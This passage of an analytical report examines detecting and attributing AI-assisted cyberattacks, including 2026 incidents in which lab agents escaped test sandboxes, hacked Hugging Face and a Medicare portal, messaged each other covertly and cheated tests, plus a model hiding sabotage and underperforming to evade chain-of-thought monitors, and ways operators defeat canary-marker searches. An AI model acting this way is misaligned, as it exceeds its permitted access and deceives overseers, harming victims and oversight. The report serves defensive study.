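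Dividing the work weakens the method of counting flags. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example sends ten requests to each of five providers, and each provider uses the same threshold of five flags. The chance of reaching it at any one provider is about 3.3%, so the chance that at least one of them investigates is

1 − 0.967^5 ≈ 0.15.

The chance of detecting misuse was 98% when a single provider saw all 50 requests, but it falls when the requests are split among providers. A lower threshold would help, but each provider would then investigate many more innocent accounts. Pooling flags would recover most of the loss, though providers would have to share information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

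Closing an account is also a weak sanction when the attacker can cheaply get another. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), from the security company Intezer, describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without checking identities and pay for a real account on the buyer's behalf. The provider can still detect the misuse and close the account, but it has no usable identity to pursue.

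Attackers can avoid providers by running open-weight models on their own hardware or on someone else's. Fishbein and a colleague scanned about 4,500 machines running self-hosted AI software and found some open to strangers on each of the eleven platforms they examined. The models on these machines are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, so monitoring may still force attackers to choose between a more capable model and a less closely watched one. Google regards the cost of premium models and computing power as a main barrier for attackers. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities of the agents in that incident. If so, attackers will give up less capability by leaving hosted models.

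The Israeli news site Ynet reports that UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and installs open-weight models there. The group gets free computing power and avoids the monitoring on commercial APIs. No provider can read the group's prompts, but the model runs on the victim's machines. A victim that notices the extra computing costs may find the model's files and perhaps the prompts, which is more evidence than it would have if the group had used a hosted model.

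Even for hosted models, a provider doesn't see every request. Under AWS's standard arrangement, for example, Anthropic can't compare prompts sent through Bedrock with the traffic on its own API. With zero data retention, a provider can check a request as it arrives but can't search old prompts when a victim reports an attack months later.

### Records that nobody had examined

In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems weeks or months earlier. Both companies already had the evidence but found it only after they searched for it.

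According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The first incident happened in April. Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and had identified all three by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

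The search took about a day, but the earliest evidence had been available for around three months. Occasional spot checks would probably not have found it sooner, because only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were part of the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Someone had to search specifically for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

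In part of one incident, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after roughly an hour without using Anthropic's records, but by then it had run on 15 machines. Only Anthropic's transcripts could readily connect the package to a test of Claude.

OpenAI took longer to notify its victim. On 18 June, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the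 discovery to 11 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

About twelve weeks passed between the breach and the notification. For nearly eight of them, OpenAI had the records but didn't know what they contained. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the remaining month to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, since the review covered billions of runs and a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But Anthropic took only three days to notify the organisations after identifying its incidents. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and added the details later.

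Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed the warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed.

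A provider may also know of an incident and not disclose it. OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that they infer employees probably found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but the edit history can't show who at OpenAI knew or when.

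These delays don't measure how well the companies monitor their customers. Anthropic ran its tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for the public versions of its models, and says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. But the companies were investigating their own tests, so they did not have to identify an unknown user or worry about a customer's privacy. Evidence still went unexamined for weeks, so a provider may not promptly find everything in its customers' logs.

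### Monitoring the chain of thought

Providers can also use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, usually along with its tool calls and answers, and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour. Customers can't do this because they don't receive the raw reasoning.

During a hacking test, a model is supposed to scan machines and try passwords, so its tool calls look like an attack even when nothing is wrong. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's reasoning in all four runs against one organisation showed that it had eventually recognised the target as a real system, but it continued anyway. A monitor that read this reasoning at the time could have distinguished a real intrusion from the exercise more easily than one that saw only the commands.

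Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was already using such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic. For its retrospective review, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at catching that kind of behaviour. If the current system benefited from the same work, the monitors available in July might have done worse.

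OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This monitoring addresses the problem of unread records, provided the model's reasoning still reveals what it is doing.

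That became less certain with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When pushed to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors.

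OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is more likely to stay within the limits it is given. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often. Nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary work, and its other tests also favour Astra. Still, to the extent that the flags depended on the model's reasoning, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A check based only on the models' actions would help to show whether Astra misbehaved less or was detected less often.

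Outside experts seem more worried about later models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Several experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

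Harder-to-monitor reasoning matters less for catching malicious customers. A user who wants help breaking into a company usually has to ask for it, and the provider can read the request and see any tool calls that run on its servers. The agent's reasoning is more important when the user asked for something harmless and the agent went further on its own, as in the Medicare case. Even then, the agent's connections to the portal would have been evidence of the breach, regardless of what it wrote about them.

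OpenAI now gives users some of this oversight. IT Brief New Zealand describes a monitor that can pause a long agent session and let the user review what happened before deciding whether to continue. This helps a customer whose agent has misunderstood its task or obeyed a malicious email, but if the user is the attacker, the alert has to go to someone else.

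## Attributing an attack to a model, an account and an operator

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the victim will want to know who the attacker is. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a problem that is either solved or unsolved. Investigators first use technical evidence to work out how the intrusion happened, then build a profile of the attacker, and finally judge who was responsible and why. Their conclusions usually become less certain as they proceed, because the traces on a computer can show how someone got in but rarely what they wanted.

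The provider of a hosted model can usually look up the model and the account used in an attack, but it has to infer the operator and may know almost nothing about the sponsor.

### Who holds the evidence

In the table below, the provider is whichever company served the model, which for some customers is a cloud reseller such as AWS.

| Question | Evidence that normally only the provider holds | Evidence that others may hold |
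|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | The model version in the request log | Text and commands that reached the victim |
| Which account paid? | The account behind the session, its payment details and linked accounts | The account owner's own copy of its requests |
| Who controlled the account? | Sign-in addresses, all the prompts, and the times when a person typed them | The attacker's servers, domain registrations and online profiles |
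| Who sponsored that person? | Any instructions or documents the person pasted into a prompt | Intercepted messages, bank records and informants |

The times in the third row may matter more as agents do more of the work. Rid and Buchanan cite a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, whose control servers were active during Shanghai business hours and inactive at lunchtime and on weekends. An agent can work through the night, so the victim's logs may no longer show when the operator was awake, though the provider's logs often still do.

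Other evidence on the victim's side is getting weaker too. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that this no longer works because AI gives individuals similar abilities. Another traditional clue is reused code, which linked the malware Stuxnet and Duqu to the same developers. One group in Anthropic's report had agents that modified and rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, which probably leaves less code for investigators to match.

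The provider still needs outside help to identify the sponsor. Rid and Buchanan use the word "aperture" for the range of sources that investigators can draw on. When spies broke into US defence and research networks in 1998, investigators could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they combined computer evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings. AI providers don't have their own intelligence agents or satellites. Anthropic's identification of a Russian propaganda operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic started with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that also independently confirmed who was involved.

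Sometimes a provider identifies the operator but not who, if anyone, the operator was working for. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles. It also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic did not name a sponsor for the group, although some of the material the group collected matched a state's interests.

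### Four cases that separate the questions

Anyone who copies an API key can send requests on its owner's account. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist did this for a month in 2026 while attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker's software searched public containers (packaged programs) for exposed keys and rotated among those that worked, so that the malicious requests blended with the owners' ordinary traffic. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

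When an attacker uses a stolen key, the log correctly identifies the model and the account, but an investigator who stopped there would accuse the victim. The key's owner can help by comparing its own records with the provider's. If the provider logged 12,000 requests last week and the owner's application sent 9,000, the other 3,000 probably came from the thief, and their network addresses and prompts are the best lead.

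When a reseller pools accounts, only the reseller can match a request to its customer, unless the prompt itself identifies the user. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so a typical account would not have looked busy. One user, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted camera surveillance of a targeted person. The model was Claude, the account belonged to a proxy network, and the user thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic is accusing a competitor, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs.

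When an attacker hijacks an agent, the account holder is the genuine operator but meant no harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. They treat the account as responsible for the session and the attacker as the immediate cause of the harm. Finding the account lets the provider stop the agent and warn its owner. The attacker may never have had an account with the provider, so investigators need the planted text to find them. That text should be in the session log and may lead to the page or email it came from.

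If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no provider or account. Investigators who find the model's files can identify the model from a hash, but anyone could have downloaded it. They then have to rely on ordinary evidence, which can be very good. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to trace the online name "cpyy" to Chen Ping, then used details in his photo albums to connect him to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they note that other security companies are more sceptical of research on individuals. The method would work just as well today against someone running a downloaded model.

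### Recognising a model from its output

Victims can look for signs of a model in what an attacker sent them, but even establishing that one was involved takes some judgement. In an October 2025 report described by The Stack, the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that a hacking group was using language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense, and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. This kind of evidence doesn't show which model the group used.

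A watermark could help attribute a text to a model. In the most common scheme, the provider's software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step and makes the model more likely to choose green tokens, which a detector then counts. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token phishing email contains 140 green tokens. Ordinary text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1, so the email is more than five standard deviations above the average and almost certainly carries the watermark. A 20-token command with the same share of green tokens would have 14, but ordinary text of that length would have at least 14 about 6% of the time. Many intrusions leave the victim with commands and very little prose. An attacker can also remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text.

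Fingerprinting methods such as LLMmap rely on a model's answers to chosen questions. They might work on a scam agent that chats with its victims, but not on an agent that only scans a server, because it won't answer questions.

Chocron and colleagues correctly object that neither method distinguishes between the many customers who share a model. But an investigator who identified the model would still know which company to ask about the account. An attacker can defeat both methods by rewriting the output, and could even make it resemble the output of another company's model.

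### Tracing an agent with a planted marker

A victim can see what an agent does, and the provider can see which accounts are running sessions, but neither can tell which session belongs to the attack. Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two with a marker, which they call a canary. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, makes the request on the victim's behalf. The protocol works like this:

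1. The authority chooses a random marker, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and places it in something the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the marker there, for example in a filename on a server.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker, using the time of the message or an alert that goes off when the agent opens the file. It adds a margin for delays and clock differences, then sends the marker and the time window to every participating provider.
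3. Each provider searches the model inputs of all sessions active in that window. The authority doesn't see anyone else's conversations.
4. The provider's software ranks the matching sessions and shows the account behind each. Staff review them before they warn or suspend a customer, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation.

False matches are very unlikely if the marker is random and long enough. Suppose 10 million sessions are active in the window, each containing one random string of the same form as the marker. A 40-bit marker has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so the expected number of chance matches is

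10,000,000 / 2^40 ≈ 0.00001.

The authority could run 100,000 such searches and expect about one false match. A shorter code of six random letters and digits, as in RMA-7T4Q19, allows only about 2.2 billion combinations, so the authority could expect one false match in about 200 searches.

In the tests, the search found every marker that had reached the model. Markers sometimes failed to reach it because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. In one test, a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking code. Markers in filenames still got through 90% of the time, compared with 24% for markers in a page's hidden metadata. The filter also removed information the agent needed. The agent solved 46% of a set of hacking exercises without the filter and 27% with it.

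The authority may not have to plant a marker. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long string as a marker if the agent read it and it appears in no other session in the window. Many web servers already attach a random identifier to each response. A victim that keeps these identifiers could request a search for them after an attack, provided that the agent passed one to the model and the provider still has the log. Preparing for this would take a security team very little work.

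### Operators who try to avoid the search

An operator who wants to hide can have a program rewrite everything before the model reads it, which would destroy a random code. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style, such as an angry tone or a particular page layout. Each marker is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination, for example five out of a list of thirty, and has a language model work them into the text. The provider runs a classifier on each session and reports those with at least a set number of the chosen markers.

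The team tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent attempting fifteen hacking exercises. The table shows the share of marked sessions found when the authority planted five properties. In "rephrasing", the operator paraphrased everything. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knew the full list of possible properties and changed every one it recognised.

| Setting | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
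|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The results for web pages and hacking exercises may be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more data to classify them by. The false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

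The protocol relies on the operator not knowing which properties the authority chose. Suppose an operator always removes the same ten of the thirty properties from conversations. The search fails if at least three of the authority's five are among them, which has a probability of

Σ C(10, i) × C(20, 5 − i) / C(30, 5) ≈ 0.19,

where the sum runs from i = 3 to 5. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to remove 28 of the thirty. But the tests suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since targeted rewriting defeated about four in five searches of conversations.

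Rewriting damages the content. In a version with nine planted properties, it doubled the length of messages and removed about 28% of names and 27% of numbers, details a scammer would probably want to keep. The search still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. When the provider required six of nine properties, an operator who instead discarded every suspicious conversation would also lose 84% of the ordinary ones.

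False matches seem to me the more serious problem for a large provider.

 Even with the stricter rule of six properties out of nine, 0.2% of unmarked conversations matched, and 0.2% of 10 million is 20,000. The authority could narrow the window until it contained only 10,000 sessions, which would leave about 20 to review. It could also plant a new random combination each time the agent returned. Three rounds would leave an expected

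10,000,000 × 0.002³ ≈ 0.08

false matches, if the errors were independent. They wouldn't be entirely, because some conversations naturally contain many of the properties and would keep matching. The rule also finds only 79% of marked conversations, so the right one would match all three times only about half the time. A search of this kind gives investigators a list of suspects, and a provider shouldn't close an account because of a single match.

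### Which provider to ask

The protocol works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the right provider takes part. An authority that doesn't know the provider has to ask all of them, including cloud resellers and companies that host open-weight models. With a 40-bit marker, even fifty providers of the size in the example would produce only about 0.0005 chance matches. A lack of matches is harder to interpret, because the agent may use a provider that wasn't asked or run a downloaded model, the marker may never have reached the model, or the customer may have zero data retention.

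A genuine match can also point to the wrong person. An operator who noticed the marker could quickly email copies to other people's assistants, and those people's accounts would then match too. If the operator used a stolen key or a pooled account, the search would lead to the key's owner or the reseller, and investigators would have to continue from there.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on their own data and agents, not on a provider's live service. They want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies and to record each request. Without such limits, a website owner could use markers to find out which customers' assistants had visited a page.

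### Agents that identify themselves

Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol so that operators don't have to register in advance and agents don't have to identify themselves constantly. An agent identifier would require advance registration, constant identification or both. In a simple version, the operator registers with a trusted body and receives a secret key, and the agent signs each request it makes. A website can check the signature and look up whom to contact without asking a model provider. This would also work for agents that run on downloaded models.

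A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the operator's key, but not which model ran or whether the operator wanted the action. If an attacker hijacks a company's agent, the signature still identifies the company, so the victim at least knows whom to contact. If an attacker steals the key and uses it elsewhere, the signature identifies the key's owner even though the attacker sent the request.

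A malicious operator can leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse agents without a signed identifier, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser may look like a person, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in a server can bypass the check. Identifiers would therefore help most with agents that malfunction or get hijacked, because their owners have no reason to hide.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

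Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes attacks on roughly 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It says the group used Claude Code for 80–90% of the tactical work. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

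The report, published in November, doesn't give the evidence that China was responsible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of it in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

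The working hours are the easiest evidence to weigh. If a group from another country took one weekday in ten off, it would have about a 10% chance of being idle on a given Chinese holiday, so the pause raises the odds of a Chinese group relative to a foreign one by at most a factor of about ten. The pause doesn't distinguish a ministry from a private contractor, and a foreign group could imitate the schedule. The overlap with earlier attacks could be much stronger evidence of a sponsor, but readers can't judge it without the details.

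Critics focused on the report's lack of indicators of compromise. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this and said the techniques were off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without indicators, organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. This matters because Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude and may not have known about every target. The Stack contrasts the report with Volexity's, which did include indicators.

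Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to publish them. He didn't elaborate. One possible reason is that publication alerts attackers. Rid and Buchanan write that the operators of the Careto spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of a public report. They still generally favour openness, because it makes an attribution more credible, lets other experts improve it and helps other organisations defend themselves. Anthropic had already banned the accounts, so it probably had less to lose by alerting the group, although investigators may still have been watching the group's other servers.

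Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Their choice is less surprising given Anthropic's later report, which describes many Chinese users, including AI companies, making great efforts to access Claude, though that evidence also comes from Anthropic.

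None of these objections shows that the attribution is wrong. Anthropic was in a good position to know which model and accounts the group used. Its claim about the sponsor depends on comparisons with other attacks, and the public cannot check most of those comparisons.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic gave readers more to check in its September 2026 report. In one case, a group it calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole drone technology. Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. It also says that one operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz", and that the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage.

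Anthropic also names the group's malware and describes how it attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had documented in July. Other investigators can compare these details with their own cases. For some other operations in the report, Anthropic publishes indicators of compromise, including the web domains and a network address used in a dating-app fraud.

The agreement with public reporting is reassuring, but it's hard to say how much it adds. The two are separate lines of evidence if Anthropic reached its conclusion from its own logs before comparing it with the reporting, but they are less independent than they seem if its analysts started from the reporting and looked for matching activity.

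Published indicators of this group's attacks may also go out of date quickly. Rid and Buchanan divide indicators into single items such as network addresses, computed values such as file hashes, and patterns of behaviour. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, which changes the hashes. It is harder for the group to change its behaviour, such as registering its own devices in victims' cloud accounts and redirecting hotel guests' traffic to its servers. A security team can look for an unfamiliar device in its accounts without knowing which model the attackers used.

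## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither Hugging Face nor the company running the agents knew at first who was responsible. Each had part of the evidence, and they found out on 20 July, when they compared some of it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, to assess GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

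| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Unknowingly handles requests that agents make with other people's access tokens | One team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | – | Responders trace a network alert to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 5 July | – | Responders find that someone has taken over an internal server |
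| 11–13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts off the attacker | Has the agents' transcripts but doesn't know what they contain |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion and says it doesn't know which model was used | – |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | – | Gets an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Confirms that the two companies have found the same stolen credentials | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
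| 21 July | – | Tells the public |

### Two separate investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious combinations of security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. In a few hours they reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Most of the attacking agents actually ran on a model that only a few OpenAI staff had ever used, so nobody outside OpenAI could have named it as a candidate.

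Hugging Face was able to defend itself without the missing name. By 16 July it had closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew were stolen and reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day because it was worried about its own data. By then, Hugging Face's production credentials had been on one of OpenAI's internal servers for six days. The agents had posted the credentials there at 05:04 UTC on 11 July, 26 minutes after they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems.

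On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's research systems, which agents were now attacking. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the activity played no part in that intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

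On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two after the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server.

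The credentials served the same purpose as the markers that Chocron and colleagues want investigators to plant, because they were strings unlikely to appear by chance in the records of both victim and provider. The hostname was a more ambiguous clue, because an attacker might have broken into OpenAI as well. OpenAI doesn't report when Hugging Face found the hostname, so it's unclear whether it could have led to an earlier answer.

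### OpenAI's earlier signals

The three signals before the attack on Hugging Face came too early to reveal it, but they could have led OpenAI to stop the tests, or at least to suspect its own agents when it read Hugging Face's announcement.

In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the server this way and also noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not describe a response to either observation.

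On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a program scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary. Scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert seem less serious than it was.

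The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained full control of the server. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July with a rebuilt server. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC that night.

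This was a reasonable way to handle a flaw in a server, but the agents were still looking for ways out, and repairing one flaw left them free to find another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or did not appreciate what it meant. Their own responders had identified the board eight days before the server was taken offline. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

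By 16 July, different people at OpenAI knew that an agent had reached the internet without permission in May, that agents in a hacking test had used the Artifactory server to reach other parts of the research network in June, and that someone had since taken over the server. Hugging Face's announcement described an autonomous attacker that ran in many short-lived sandboxes and seemed to be built on a tool for security research. Anyone who put these facts together would have had good reason to search the transcripts. Hugging Face could have supplied search terms, such as the names of its internal servers.

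### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

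The blocking is understandable, because a classifier cannot tell from an exploit whether an attacker or an investigator submitted it. To distinguish them, the provider has to know who is asking. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards. But the company was at a disadvantage, because the attacking agents ran without OpenAI's usual classifiers while Hugging Face had to work around them.

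A provider can make exceptions. OpenAI later invited outside researchers to study the attack, and when they ran into the same classifiers, it gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. But they were working in OpenAI's offices, two weeks after the intrusion. A victim needs help within hours, so it would have to arrange an exception before an attack.

Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Keeping a model ready to run locally is easier for Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, than for a hospital or a small manufacturer.

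### What outsiders recovered without OpenAI

GLM-5.2 was good enough for a detailed reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 28 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face used open-weight models to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted.

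Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching its own logs to logs the agents had left on an outside machine for running code. The reconstruction starts two days before the break-in, so it can't have relied on Hugging Face's own logs alone. The outside machine was apparently a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Evidence on a third organisation's computer therefore let Hugging Face follow the attack without help from OpenAI.

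Some of the evidence was public during the attack. The agents passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and uploaded encrypted pieces of a stolen file to another. Anyone could have downloaded this material, but nobody had a reason to look for it among the site's other datasets.

For about a week, Hugging Face's account of the intrusion was much fuller than OpenAI's. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's account. Willison (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped when he wrote *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI gave a detailed talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before its written report.

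The traces outside OpenAI showed what the agents did, but finding out how many there were and why they did it required OpenAI's transcripts.

### What METR and Redwood Research received

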